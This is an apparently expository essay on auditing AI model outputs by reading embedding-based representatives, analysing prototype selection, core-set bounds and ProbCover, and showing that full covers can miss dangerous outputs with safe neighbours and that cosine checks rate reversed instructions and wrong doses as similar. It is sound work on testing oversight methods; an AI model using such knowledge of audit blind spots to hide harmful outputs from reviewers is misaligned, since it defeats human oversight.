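Randomised rounding has a proved bound. It first lets every α and ξ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the task into a linear program that standard software can solve. It then treats the resulting fractions as probabilities, draws about 2 ln n random selections for a class of n items, and keeps everything selected in any draw. More than half the time, the result is a valid solution with an objective value at most 2 ln n times the minimum. Otherwise, the algorithm starts again. For the 1,194 images of the digit 0, 2 ln n is about 14.

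They prefer a greedy algorithm, because the linear program can be slow and takes a lot of memory on large data sets. At each step it adds the candidate with the largest value of

(items of its class newly covered) − (items of other classes covered) − λ,

and it stops when no candidate has a positive value. This isn't the greedy rule with the logarithmic bound, which would pick the lowest price per newly covered item. They defend their rule by experience, writing that it "does not in our experience do noticeably worse".

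Their rule can do much worse than the standard one. Suppose one candidate covers all 100 items of its class and 40 items of another class. Two other candidates each cover about half of the 100, together cover all of them, and cover nothing from any other class. Their rule picks the first candidate, because 100 − 40 is more than 50, and then stops with 40 wrong covers. The standard rule picks the other two and ends with none. Real data may rarely look like this, but the example shows that the bounds for greedy set cover don't carry over to the method people are most likely to run under that name.

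### What a fixed radius pays attention to

On the digits, Bien and Tibshirani used a distance designed to ignore differences such as the slant and thickness of a stroke. They tested the prototypes by giving each of 2,007 new images the label of its nearest prototype. The best result was an error rate of 2.49%, using 3,372 of the 7,291 original images as prototypes. Using all of them gave 3.09%.

The improvement is about 12 test images. It is also somewhat overstated, as they acknowledge, because they chose the best radius by its error on those same images. It is safer to conclude that, over a wide range of radii, the method discarded more than half of the data without losing accuracy.

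The number of prototypes for each digit is more revealing.

| Digit | Images | Prototypes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,194 | 493 | 41% |
| 1 | 1,005 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 731 | 661 | 90% |
| 3 | 658 | 551 | 84% |
| 7 | 645 | 101 | 16% |

The method kept only 7 of the 1,005 ones because people write that digit with the least variation. The average distance between two ones was less than half the average for any other digit. The greedy algorithm first picked a one that covered 986 ones, including itself, and four images of other digits. After the first 458 picks, each of the remaining 2,914 prototypes, 86% of the total, covered only one new image, itself.

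A fixed radius therefore gives more prototypes to classes whose members vary more, so a small, varied class can get more than a large class whose members are alike. Bien and Tibshirani regard this as an advantage, and it is one for their purpose, because a specialist needs more examples to see how people write a 2 than to see how they write a 1.

Variety is a poor guide to what an auditor should read. Suppose a model has answered 400 questions about the dose of one drug in nearly identical words, and has also written 400 bedtime stories that are all different. With a fixed radius, a full cover might need one representative for the dose answers and hundreds for the stories. If every dose is wrong, reading one answer is enough to find out. But if only a few are wrong, the auditor would want to read many more of the dose answers and hardly any of the stories.

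### What is lost without verdicts

In an audit, the classes would be "safe" and "dangerous", and the labels would be the auditor's verdicts. But the auditor can label an output only after reading it, so the algorithm has to choose which outputs they read before those outputs have labels.

Suppose we knew every verdict in the log of 10,000 outputs. In the group of 400 that mixes safe and dangerous outputs, a safe prototype would cover 388 outputs correctly and 12 wrongly, so it is worth adding. A dangerous prototype would reverse those counts, so the method would never pick one. The best solution has 89 safe prototypes and one dangerous one, from the group of five dangerous outputs. Its total is 24.009. The 12 dangerous outputs in the group of 400 contribute 12 for having no prototype of their own class and another 12 for lying within the radius of a safe one. The 90 prototypes add 0.009.

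So even with perfect labels, the method would not show the auditor a dangerous output from the large group. The labels would still be useful, because the auditor could tell from the 24 points of penalty that safe representatives were standing for dangerous outputs. Bien and Tibshirani found similar omissions in real data. When they applied the method to 1,708 proteins, 45 of them from one family, it gave no prototype to clusters with too many members of the other class nearby.

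Without verdicts, every output belongs to the same class, so no representative can cover an output of another class. Every ηᵢ is therefore zero, and each representative adds the same amount, λ, to the total. The formula reduces to the ordinary problem of finding the smallest full cover. Its solution for this log still has 90 representatives, but the total falls from 24.009 to 0.009. That total would be the same if the log contained no dangerous outputs.

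Reading in stages would help only a little, because after 50 outputs the auditor has 50 verdicts, but the penalty depends mostly on the verdicts of the 9,950 unread outputs.

### The core-set bound

If labels aren't available, any guarantee about verdicts has to come from the distances. The best-known attempt to derive one is by Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They wanted to choose which images people should label so that a classifier trained on those images would perform well on the whole collection. The central quantity is the gap between the classifier's average loss on the whole collection and its average loss on the labelled images, where loss is a measure of how wrong its answers are. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − γ,

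gap ≤ r × (a + b × L × C) + √(L² ln(1/γ) / 2N).

Here r is the largest distance from any image to its nearest labelled image, L is the largest possible loss, C is the number of classes and N is the number of images. The constants a and b limit how fast the loss and the probability of a label, respectively, can change with distance. The square root is small when N is large.

The choice of images affects the formula through r, so Sener and Savarese chose images that make r small, which is the k-centre problem. In their experiments on three image-recognition tasks, this method beat random choice and every other method they tried.

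An auditor would like a formula of this kind very much. They could measure the radius, read the representatives, and calculate how far the verdicts on the unread outputs could differ from the verdicts on those they had read. Whether this works depends on a and b. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, goes through the proof to find out what it assumes. There are four assumptions about each item and its nearest labelled item:

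1. The loss is never below 0 or above L.
2. For any given label, the loss on the two items differs by at most a times the distance between them.
3. The probability of each label differs between the two items by at most b times that distance.
4. At the labelled item, the loss is zero for every label that has a positive probability there.

Sener and Savarese state the last assumption as zero loss on the labelled images, which is weaker when labels are partly random. In Equilbey's example, a fair coin decides every label, and a classifier trained on one labelled item predicts that item's label everywhere. It makes no error on that item, and the right-hand side of the formula is close to zero for a large collection, but the classifier is wrong about half the time. This could happen in an audit if competent readers would disagree about whether an output is dangerous. If the auditor's verdicts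 are always correct, they aren't random, and the two versions of the assumption are equivalent.

An audit depends mostly on the assumption about label probabilities. This assumption is a graded form of premise 3 of the audit argument, that outputs within the radius of each other get the same verdict. If verdicts aren't random, the probability that an output is dangerous is either 0 or 1. Let the separation, Δ, be the smallest distance between a dangerous and a safe output in the log. The probability changes by 1 across that distance, so b must be at least 1/Δ. An auditor who doesn't know which outputs are dangerous can't know Δ, so they can't put a number on b.

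Equilbey also points out that the proof doesn't use any property specific to k-centre selection. The bound holds for any selection method that doesn't use the labels of unchosen items, including random selection, with whatever radius the resulting selection has.

### Purity

The proof compares each item with its nearest labelled item, then replaces every distance with the largest one, r. Equilbey skips that last step and keeps two averages, the mean distance from an item to its nearest labelled item and the share of items whose nearest labelled item has a different label. The remaining share is the purity. In an audit, this is the share of outputs that would get the same verdict as their nearest representative.

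These averages give a bound that needs neither the assumption about label probabilities nor the one about zero loss. Weight each labelled item by the number of items nearest to it. The average loss on the whole collection then differs from the weighted average on the labelled items by at most

a × (mean distance, counting only items whose labels match) + L × (1 − purity).

An item's loss differs from that of its nearest labelled item by at most *a* times the distance between them if they have the same label, and by at most *L* if they have different labels.

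To apply this to an audit, count a dangerous output as a loss of 1 and a safe output as a loss of 0. The loss then depends only on the verdict, so a is 0 and L is 1, and the bound becomes

| share of dangerous outputs in the log − weighted share among the representatives | ≤ 1 − purity.

The bound holds for every log and every selection, but it is circular in the case that matters most, when all representatives are safe. The outputs whose verdict differs from that of their nearest representative are then exactly the dangerous ones. So 1 − purity is the share of dangerous outputs, and the bound reduces to the fact that this share is no larger than itself. To calculate the purity, the auditor would first have to find the share of dangerous outputs, which is what the audit is meant to establish.

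An audit can also fail when purity is high. If the auditor reads one safe output from each of the 50 larger groups in the log of 10,000, purity is 99.83%, even though the auditor has missed all 17 dangerous outputs.

Yehuda and colleagues use a stricter measure to choose the radius for ProbCover. They count an item as pure only if everything in its neighbourhood has the same label. In the log of 10,000, all 400 outputs in the mixed group fail this test and the other 9,600 pass, so 96% of the outputs are pure. That is above their 95% threshold, so a radius that hides 12 dangerous outputs among 388 safe ones would satisfy their rule even if the labels were the true verdicts.

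In practice, ProbCover's rule for choosing its radius uses clusters in place of labels, and this substitute is unreliable even for ordinary image classes. Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, found that ProbCover's accuracy depends heavily on the radius and that the rule often chooses a bad one. The original code wasn't available, so they wrote their own version of the rule, which might explain some of the failures. With that version, ProbCover was the best method on one image collection and clearly worse than two other methods on two more collections.

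Another response is to change how distance is measured. *Fermat ProbCover* (Bhusal, Do and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with 600 points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A circle around the tip of one crescent crosses the gap and includes points from the other. The paper replaces straight-line distance with the smallest total over all routes through the data, where each hop adds its length raised to some power. With a power of 3, one hop of length 1 adds 1, while ten hops of length 0.1 add only 0.01 in total. Neighbourhoods then extend along crowded regions and rarely cross empty ones. In the illustration, the new neighbourhood contains more points than the circle, and most of them belong to the right class.

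This should help when a sparsely populated gap separates the classes, but it would not help when dangerous outputs are scattered among hundreds of similar safe ones. The auditor also cannot use it to determine which situation they are in, since that again depends on the verdicts.

### When the radius is below the separation

If every output is within r of its nearest representative, and r is smaller than Δ, then every output has the same verdict as its nearest representative, because outputs with different verdicts are at least Δ apart. Purity is then 100%, and if all the representatives are safe, so is every output in the log.

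The six replies from the shop's AI assistant show why Δ matters. The radius was 0.02, and the auditor read B, D and F. Suppose only F, the reply about the broken zip, is dangerous. Its nearest safe neighbour is E, 60 degrees away, so Δ is 0.5, far above the radius. Any full cover with this radius must include F, so the auditor finds the danger.

Now suppose that C, one of the replies about refunds, is the only dangerous one. Its nearest safe neighbour is B, 10 degrees away, so the separation Δ is 0.015, which is smaller than the radius. The auditor reads B and wrongly concludes that C is safe. With a radius below Δ, every reply would cover only itself, and the auditor would have to read all six. The embeddings, distances and representatives are the same in both cases, so the auditor cannot tell the cases apart by any computation done before reading.

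The auditor can't safely estimate Δ from a sample either. The smallest distance between a dangerous and a safe output in the sample is at least as large as the smallest such distance in the whole log, and may be much larger. The estimate can therefore make a radius look small enough when it is too large. If every output in the sample is safe, the auditor has no estimate.

A weaker condition uses the mean distance. When all representatives are safe, each dangerous output is at least Δ from its nearest representative, so

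share of dangerous outputs ≤ (mean distance to the nearest representative) / Δ.

Equilbey's mean-distance bound takes this form when verdicts aren't random. It remains useful when a few isolated outputs are far from any representative, but it is too weak to rule out rare dangerous outputs. If the mean distance is a fifth of Δ, up to 20% of the log could be dangerous. Ruling out even one dangerous output among 10,000 would require a mean distance of less than a ten-thousandth of Δ.

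The same reasoning limits the core-set bound. Since the gap can never exceed L, a bound is informative only if it is below L. Equilbey shows that the original formula can't get below L unless r is smaller than Δ/C. With ten classes, that is a tenth of the radius at which every item already has the same label as its nearest labelled neighbour. A sharper version of the proof removes the factor C, but the radius still has to be smaller than Δ, so the formula gives a useful number only when the labels of all the items are already determined.

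### How the bound did on real images

Equilbey measured these quantities on three collections: 600 artificial points in the plane from two overlapping classes, 1,297 small images of handwritten digits, and 2,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For MNIST, Equilbey used eight distances. Four of them, such as the straight-line distance between raw pixels, used no labels. The other four came from networks trained on between 100 and 20,000 other labelled images.

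Each run started with 20 random labelled items and added between 8 and 128 more. Equilbey compared choosing the added items at random, by farthest-first selection, and by greedy k-medoids, which repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the mean distance. Each run then trained a simple classifier on the labelled items, and each combination was repeated 50 times.

The radius stayed far above Δ on the images. The table gives the share of a collection that would need labels before the radius, or the mean distance, falls below Δ.

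| Collection and distance | Radius below Δ: any method needs at least | Radius below Δ: farthest-first needs | Mean distance below Δ: greedy k-medoids needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digits | 3.3% | 53.9% | 6.9% |
| MNIST, raw pixels | 18.7% | 89.5% | 27.8% |
| MNIST, cosine-based distance between pixels | 8.6% | 88.8% | 20.8% |
| MNIST, network trained on 20,000 labels | 30.1% | 88.0% | 27.7% |

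The last row is the most discouraging for an audit. The network used to compute that distance recognised 95% of new digits correctly, so its embedding reflects the labels well. Farthest-first selection would still require labelling 88% of the collection, because Δ depends on the single closest pair of images with different labels. A better embedding can move nearly all sixes away from nearly all zeros but still leave one badly written pair close together. These results don't show whether text embeddings keep dangerous outputs away from safe ones at all.

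Equilbey learned nothing about the images from any of the bounds that an auditor could use without knowing all the labels. Even the purity bound on the classifier's loss, which uses all the labels, never fell below 1.40 in 6,750 runs with fixed distances, although the loss can't exceed 1.

A bound that is too loose to use can still identify the better of two selections. Equilbey tested this by counting how often the selection with the smaller radius also had the smaller gap, which the radius is supposed to control. It usually did on the small digits when there were many labels. On the artificial points and on MNIST with raw pixels, the selection with the smaller radius more often had the larger gap.

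Farthest-first selection always achieved the smallest radius, as expected. But on MNIST its mean distance was larger than that of random choice, because it used its labels on isolated images and covered crowded regions poorly. With 148 labels and raw pixels, for 30% of the images, the nearest labelled image showed a different digit. With the four distances that used no labels, the classifier learned less from farthest-first selection than from random choice.

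Greedy k-medoids gave higher purity and a more accurate classifier than random choice on both image collections, with every distance. On the artificial points, where the classes overlap, it did not improve purity and made little difference to accuracy. So a rule that uses only distances can improve purity when the classes form reasonably distinct clusters, although the purity can't be measured from distances alone.

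The ranking of the methods isn't settled. When Equilbey retrained a small network after each batch of labels and measured distances inside it, farthest-first selection beat random choice on both image collections. Sener and Savarese had found the reverse of the k-medoids result, with farthest-first selection ahead and k-medoids ineffective. They attributed this to k-medoids failing to sample the tails of the data. But they labelled thousands of images, while Equilbey stopped at 148, which is closer to the workload of an auditor who reads 50 outputs.

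The difference in class sizes matters more for an audit. Each digit makes up roughly a tenth of these image collections, while dangerous outputs make up 0.17% of the log of 10,000. A method can raise purity by covering the crowded regions better and still never select an output from a class that small. Bae and colleagues saw signs of this when they made some image classes much rarer than others. Choosing from the densest regions could miss the small classes, and on two collections ProbCover's accuracy fell as it received more labels. Farthest-first selection generally beat random choice on these unbalanced collections, but not on the balanced ones.

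## When a cover must catch a dangerous output and when it can miss one

If the radius is smaller than the separation, every verdict on an unread output is correct, but the auditor may have to read most of the log. An auditor who only wants to know whether the log contains anything dangerous can rely on a much weaker condition. If the cover is full and at least one dangerous output has no safe output within the radius, the auditor will read a dangerous output.

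### What a full cover cannot miss

Suppose every output within the radius of a dangerous output X is also dangerous. Any full cover has a representative within that radius, so the auditor will read at least one dangerous output, whichever algorithm chose the cover.

The proof requires only that distance is the same in both directions, so it holds for one minus the cosine as well as for angles. Yehuda and colleagues use nearly the same argument to prove their error bound.

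The condition is also necessary. If every dangerous output has at least one safe output within the radius, the safe outputs alone form a full cover, because each covers itself and together they cover all the dangerous ones. An auditor who read only those would find no dangerous outputs. That cover may be far larger than necessary, but removing redundant representatives leaves a smaller cover that still contains only safe outputs.

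The six replies from the shop's AI assistant show how much weaker this condition is than requiring the radius to be below the separation. Suppose A and B are dangerous and C is safe. The separation is then 0.015, which is below the radius of 0.02, but every full cover still includes A or B because A's neighbourhood contains only those two. Greedy selection picks B, so the auditor finds the danger. The auditor would also wrongly conclude that C is dangerous, but that mistake does little harm, since anyone who finds a dangerous reply will go on to read the ones around it.

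A full cover must include even a single dangerous output if nothing else in the log resembles it, because no other output can cover it. In the log of 10,000 outputs, all five members of the isolated dangerous group have only dangerous neighbours, so a full cover must include at least one of them. The twelve dangerous outputs in the group of 400 each have 388 safe neighbours, so a full cover can include a safe output instead and miss all twelve.

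### What a partial cover leaves out

Coverage of 98% leaves 200 of the 10,000 outputs uncovered, and the auditor can't rule out from that figure alone that all 200 are dangerous.

Greedy selection allows a tighter limit, which the auditor can compute without any verdicts. If a group of outputs are all within the radius of each other and no representative covers any of them, each member's gain is at least the size of the group. The group therefore can't be larger than the largest remaining gain. After 50 picks from this log, that gain is 5, so every set of six or more mutually similar outputs has at least one member within the radius of a representative. This is more informative than "98%" and worth reporting when an auditor stops at a partial cover.

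The limit applies to each group separately. All forty groups of 5 could be dangerous, and greedy selection would still leave them until last.

Greedy selection can cover even a large set of outputs poorly if its members do not closely resemble each other. *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization* (Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the related problem of choosing a few people to start spreading a message through a network. Its simulated network had a core of 50 people and a periphery of 150. Any two people in the core had a 50% chance of being linked, and any other two had a 10% chance. A greedy algorithm that tried to reach as many people as possible chose most of its starting points in the core. With five starting points, the average person in the core had a probability above 25% of receiving the message, compared with about 5% for the average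 person in the periphery. Although the periphery was three times as large, no single starting point there reached many people. An audit could cover a varied collection of dangerous outputs poorly for the same reason.

These gaps are acceptable for some purposes. ProbCover is meant for budgets so small that Yehuda and colleagues expect the first labels to almost always miss some classes. A classifier can learn those classes later, but an auditor who stops after the first labels will not have looked at them.

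### Dangerous outputs with safe neighbours

A full cover can miss all twelve dangerous outputs in the group of 400. All 400 members have the same neighbourhood, so they tie when the algorithm reaches the group. If it breaks ties at random, it has a 12/400, or 3%, chance of picking one of the twelve. If it picks whichever member comes first in the file, the chance is 0 or 1, and the auditor doesn't know which.

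In a real log, the members of a group would not all have the same number of neighbours, and greedy selection would favour those with the most. A harmful answer worded slightly differently from the rest would probably have fewer neighbours, so its chance of being selected would be lower than its share of the group.

Reading more representatives, such as 90 instead of 20, does not help. Once the algorithm has picked one output from the group, the gains of all 400 fall to zero, so it never picks another and the auditor reads only that one.

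Software testers face this problem too. They often divide a program's possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, and try one input from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if all its inputs succeed or all of them fail. One test per class is enough when every class is homogeneous. But they point out that if even one large class mixes successes and failures, dividing the other classes more finely doesn't help. They also argue that testers can't expect every class to be homogeneous, because showing this would amount to proving the program correct.

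### The outcome for the log of 10,000

If an auditor reads k outputs chosen uniformly at random from a log of n, the probability of missing any given output is 1 − k/n. The probability of missing all of m dangerous outputs is about (1 − k/n)^m. For 50 reads from a log of 10,000 outputs, 17 of them dangerous, this is 0.995¹⁷, or about 92%, so the auditor has about an 8% chance of finding at least one.

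The table gives the chance of reading at least one dangerous output of each kind, with greedy selection breaking ties by lot.

| | Greedy, 50 reads | Random, 50 reads | Greedy, 90 reads | Random, 90 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The isolated group of 5 | 0% | 2.5% | 100% | 4.4% |
| The 12 in the group of 400 | 3% | 5.8% | 3% | 10.3% |
| Any of the 17 | 3% | 8.2% | 100% | 14.2% |

When the auditor reads 50 outputs, choosing them at random is more than twice as likely to find a dangerous one as choosing them to maximize coverage, even though the best possible selection of that size achieves 98% coverage.

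With 90 reads, covering is certain to find the isolated group, while random reading would need about 4,500 reads for a 95% chance of finding it. For the other twelve outputs, covering is still worse than random reading, and the gap widens as the number of reads grows.

The change comes entirely from the last 40 reads. A random read finds a dangerous output 0.17% of the time. The first 20 greedy reads, one from each group of 400, find one 0.15% of the time, and the next 30 never do. The last 40 find one 2.5% of the time, about fifteen times as often as random reads. Greedy selection overtakes random reading at the 53rd read. An auditor who stops at 98% because the rest "does not matter" skips the only reads that did better than random ones.

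### The limit on any rule that cannot see danger

The example could have had a different result if the dangerous outputs had been elsewhere. We can also ask what a selection rule can guarantee wherever they are.

Let pᵢ be the inclusion probability of output i, the chance that the rule picks it to be read. These probabilities add up to the expected number of reads:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = k.

If every output's chance pᵢ of being read were above k/n, the chances would sum to more than k, which is impossible with only k reads. At least one output therefore has a chance of k/n or less, and it might be the only dangerous one. A rule that doesn't use information about danger gives that output the same chance whether or not it is dangerous. So no such rule can guarantee every output a chance above k/n, which is 0.5% for 50 reads from this log.

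The same limit applies when the auditor reads in stages. Until the auditor reaches the only dangerous output, every verdict is "safe", so the rule makes the same choices as it would in a log with no dangerous outputs. The inclusion probabilities in that log also add up to k.

Uniform random reading achieves the limit because it gives every output a k/n chance of being read. A deterministic rule gives k outputs a chance of 1 and the rest a chance of 0. Becker and colleagues recall the well-known example of a mother with two children and one treat that she can't divide. She can give each child an even chance by tossing a coin, but any fixed choice leaves one child with no chance.

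Breaking ties at random is not enough to fix this. When 50 outputs are chosen greedily for reading, each output in a group of 400 has a 0.25% chance of being read and each output in a group of 60 has a 1.7% chance, but each output in a group of 5 still has no chance.

Organisers of citizens' assemblies had a similar problem. They must draw a panel from a pool of volunteers that meets quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education. An older algorithm added people one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, found that this algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection in nine of the ten real pools they examined. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%,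 but the least likely volunteer had a chance of at most 0.03%.

Their own algorithm computes the fairest possible lottery over panels that meet the quotas, then draws one panel from it. In the same pool, it raised the lowest chance of selection to 2.6%, but the quotas kept it from reaching 6.4%. Requiring a full cover in an audit similarly lowers some outputs' chances of being read. If an auditor reads exactly one output from each of the 90 groups, each output in a group of 400 has at best a 0.25% chance of being read, compared with 0.9% if the auditor reads 90 outputs at random.

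### If one reading could vouch for a neighbourhood

The limit of k/n is low because reading an output settles the verdict on that output only. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) studies a problem without that restriction, in which a gas company has a few detectors and each one reveals an attack on any nearby pipe. Let n* be the smallest number of detectors that would cover the whole network. If the company has only k, it can rotate them among the n* positions so that each position has a detector a fraction k/n* of the time. It then catches any given attack with probability at least k/n*. The paper also proves that the company must randomise if its opponent responds optimally, since a saboteur who knows a fixed arrangement can attack a pipe it leaves uncovered.

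If similar outputs are assumed to get the same verdict, reading one output reveals danger anywhere in its neighbourhood, and 50 reads would find any dangerous output in this log with a probability of at least 50/90, or 56%. Without that assumption, a reading reveals danger only in the output itself. The auditor must then read the whole log to be certain of finding a lone dangerous output, so n* equals n and the guarantee for 50 reads falls to 0.5%.

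That assumption is true for the isolated group, so rotation works there. Suppose the auditor picks 50 of the 90 groups at random and reads one random output from each. The chance of finding the isolated group rises from 0 to 56%, while average coverage falls from 98% to 56%. The chance of finding one of the twelve dangerous outputs in the group of 400 falls from 3% to 1.7%. For an auditor who can't read 90 outputs, this would have been a much better use of 50 reads in this log than the greedy cover.

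### What each side has to assume

A worst-case guarantee may be too pessimistic, since nobody arranges dangerous outputs in the worst possible way, but showing this requires a claim about where they do lie. If the 17 dangerous outputs were equally likely to be anywhere in the log, any 50 outputs would have the same 8.2% chance of including at least one of them. Greedy selection can do better than random reading only if danger is more common among the outputs it tends to select.

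Evidence from software gives the reply some support. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that many researchers independently found that the inputs that make a program fail tend to form continuous regions. Adaptive random testing uses this pattern by generating several random candidates, running the one farthest from all the tests that have passed so far, and repeating. The regions can be blocks, thin strips or scattered points, and earlier studies encountered blocks and strips more often than points.

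A cover is guaranteed to include a dangerous output only if some dangerous output has no safe output within the radius. If the cover is partial, it must also not leave out that output's neighbourhood. A block of dangerous outputs meets the first condition if it is wide enough, but a long, continuous strip narrower than the radius usually fails because its outputs have safe neighbours on either side. Scattered dangerous outputs also fail unless they are isolated. Evidence from faulty programs can't show whether harmful text forms wide enough regions in an embedding.

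Covering has an even larger advantage if we assume that exactly one of the 90 groups is dangerous throughout, and that each group is equally likely to be the one. Fifty greedy reads then have a 56% chance of finding it, compared with about 29% for 50 random reads. Random reads do worse because many of them go to large groups, which are no more likely to be dangerous than small ones. This could matter in the kind of log Tavakkol and colleagues mention, where a language model asked for training examples may write hundreds of nearly identical positive comments that obscure the few neutral or mixed ones.

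Hamlet and Taylor tested how strong such an assumption has to be. They simulated programs with 24 classes that random tests seldom reached and one that random tests reached easily, and kept the overall failure rate constant. At low overall failure rates, one test per class was clearly better than random testing if each seldom-reached class had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input. When that chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better. They conclude that dividing inputs into classes helps only when it directs more tests to places where failures are likely, and that making the classes more uniform matters much less. By this reasoning, an auditor should have some reason to suspect the odd outputs before using 40 reads on them.

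Random reading requires no assumption about where the dangerous outputs are, but it is likely to find one only if they are common. For 50 random reads to have a 95% chance of finding one, about 6% of the log would have to be dangerous. When dangerous outputs are as rare as they are in this log, random reading's guarantee still holds wherever they are, but it is of little use.

Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, assume that the tester draws at random within each group and doesn't know where the failures are. They find that testing by groups is then at least as likely to find a failure as random selection without groups, wherever the failures lie, if and only if the number of tests in each group is proportional to its size.

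For 50 reads from this log, that means one read per 200 outputs. The auditor reads two outputs from each group of 400, nine from the medium-sized groups combined, and one from all the small groups combined. The chance of finding something dangerous is 8.3%, compared with 8.2% for random reading. The method is safe, but the improvement is tiny. A full cover of 90 is far from following this rule, because it reads the groups of 5 at 80 times the rate of the groups of 400. It is certain to include the isolated group, but this makes it less likely to include any of the twelve dangerous outputs in the large one.

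Chen and colleagues defend such caution by arguing that most methods will find failures in convenient places, so testers should worry about failures in inconvenient ones. They accept that a tester willing to take more risk for better results may choose differently. An auditor looking for serious harm has more reason than most to be cautious, but a cautious rule with an 8% chance of success offers little reassurance.

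They also have the auditor give each read left over after a full cover to the group with the smallest share read so far. Here the next 20 reads would go to the groups of 400, one each, and the chance of finding one of the twelve would rise from 3% to 6%.

### Choosing the radius

Reducing the radius can only help a full cover meet the condition, because every neighbourhood either shrinks or stays the same. A dangerous output with only dangerous neighbours keeps that property, and other dangerous outputs may gain it, but the auditors have more outputs to read.

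Suppose that at a smaller radius every group of 400 or 60 splits into groups of 10, while the groups of 5 stay as they are. A full cover now takes 1,020 reads. If ten of the twelve dangerous outputs are in one group, the cover is certain to include at least one of them. If each of the twelve is in a different group with nine safe outputs, the cover has a 72% chance of including at least one, compared with 73% for reading 1,020 outputs at random. The smaller radius helps only if the dangerous outputs are closer to each other than to the safe ones around them.

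With a fixed number of reads, reducing the radius lowers coverage. At the smaller radius, 50 greedy reads cover 500 outputs, or 5% of the log. Nearly all outputs are in tied groups of equal size, so nearly all have about the same chance of being read. If the radius is so small that every output covers only itself, every gain is 1, and greedy selection with ties broken at random is the same as choosing outputs uniformly at random.

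A larger radius can raise or lower the chance of catching a dangerous output, depending on how many outputs the auditor can read. Suppose it merges the isolated group with a safe group of 60. A full cover then takes 89 reads instead of 90, but its chance of including one of the five dangerous outputs falls from 100% to 5/65, about 8%. For an auditor with only 50 reads, the chance rises from 0 to the same 8%, because greedy selection now reaches the merged group.

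Yehuda and colleagues insist on full coverage only when there are many labels. With few labels, full coverage would require a radius so large that their error bound would be uninformative, so they accept gaps. An auditor who can read only a few outputs can make the same choice, but then has no assurance about the outputs in the gaps.

A radius that works today may also stop working as the log grows. Equilbey notes that adding items to a collection can never increase the separation. New outputs can give a safe neighbour to a dangerous output that had none, but they can never take one away. If a model later writes many harmless answers that resemble an isolated harmful one, a full cover of the whole year's log may include no dangerous output, even though any full cover of January's log had to include one.

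## Whether text similarity tracks danger

A full cover can miss every dangerous output only if each of them has a safe neighbour, so the risk of this depends heavily on which texts an embedding model places close together. Researchers have measured this by changing either the meaning or the wording of a text and recording how far its embedding moves. Their results are evidence against premise 3, that outputs within the radius of each other get the same verdict.

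### Small edits that reverse the meaning

People usually reverse an instruction by changing or adding a word or two. "Give the tablets with food" becomes "Never give the tablets with food". The rewording "These pills should be taken at mealtimes" keeps the meaning but shares no words with the original. Any similarity measure based mainly on shared words will rate the reversal as closer to the original than the rewording.

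Embedding models respond strongly to shared words. They also learn a word's meaning from the words around it, so opposites such as "withhold" and "administer", which appear in similar sentences, can get similar embeddings. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tests nine models on a headline saying that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity. Eight models scored the headline as more similar to its negation than to a good paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. In one model, the headline's cosine similarity was 0.82 with the paraphrase and 0.94 with the negation.

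That example is more extreme than average. Cao also negated sentences from a standard collection of pairs that people had rated for similarity. In pairs rated nearly equivalent, the first sentence was closer to its partner than to its own negation 77% of the time. In pairs rated one step lower, the negation was closer about half the time. Adding "not" therefore moves an embedding only about as far as changing some of the details does.

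### An audit of similarity checks

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined software that uses a cosine threshold to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. In each test pair, the second text either keeps or reverses the decision in the first, and shares either most or few of its words with the first. The corpus covers two tasks with ten original sentences each, and every sentence has one variant for each of the four combinations, which makes 80 pairs. Frias ran them through nine configurations of seven embedding models.

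Each result is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faithful pair has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen reversed pair. A value of 1 means that every faithful pair scored higher than every reversed pair, 0 means the opposite, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. With two tasks and nine configurations, each comparison has 18 results.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Faithful versions with few shared words against reversals with many | 0.000 in 13 of 18 results, at most 0.040 in the rest |
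| Faithful versions against reversals with similar word overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Many shared words against few, with the decision held constant | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The examples in the first row imitate how people naturally write, and the similarity score is almost perfectly backwards on them. The second row shows that word overlap causes most of this. Frias at first believed that reversals inherently move an embedding less than rewordings do, because they did so in all 180 comparisons. But when word overlap was equal, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

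When reversals and paraphrases both shared most of their words with the original, the best two models separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, so the embeddings do contain information about meaning. But an auditor would struggle to use that information with a single radius. The best threshold shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how many words the texts shared, and a real log contains both pairs that share many words and pairs that share few.

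Frias also tested a check that a working system used to decide whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The check was meant to flag any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning, all of which scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. One of them, with a similarity of 0.96, turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer it. A stricter threshold would have helped very little, because even the best one, chosen using the correct answers, was right only 57% of the time when averaged over broken and faithful versions.

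This model did even worse on weakened obligations and on changed quantities or units than on plain negation. On two sets of changes, its AUROC for negation was 0.43 and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. For weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", it was 0.00 and 0.13, and for changed quantities or units it was 0.16 and 0.07. An answer with the wrong dose would usually be scored as more similar to the correct answer than a faithful rewording would.

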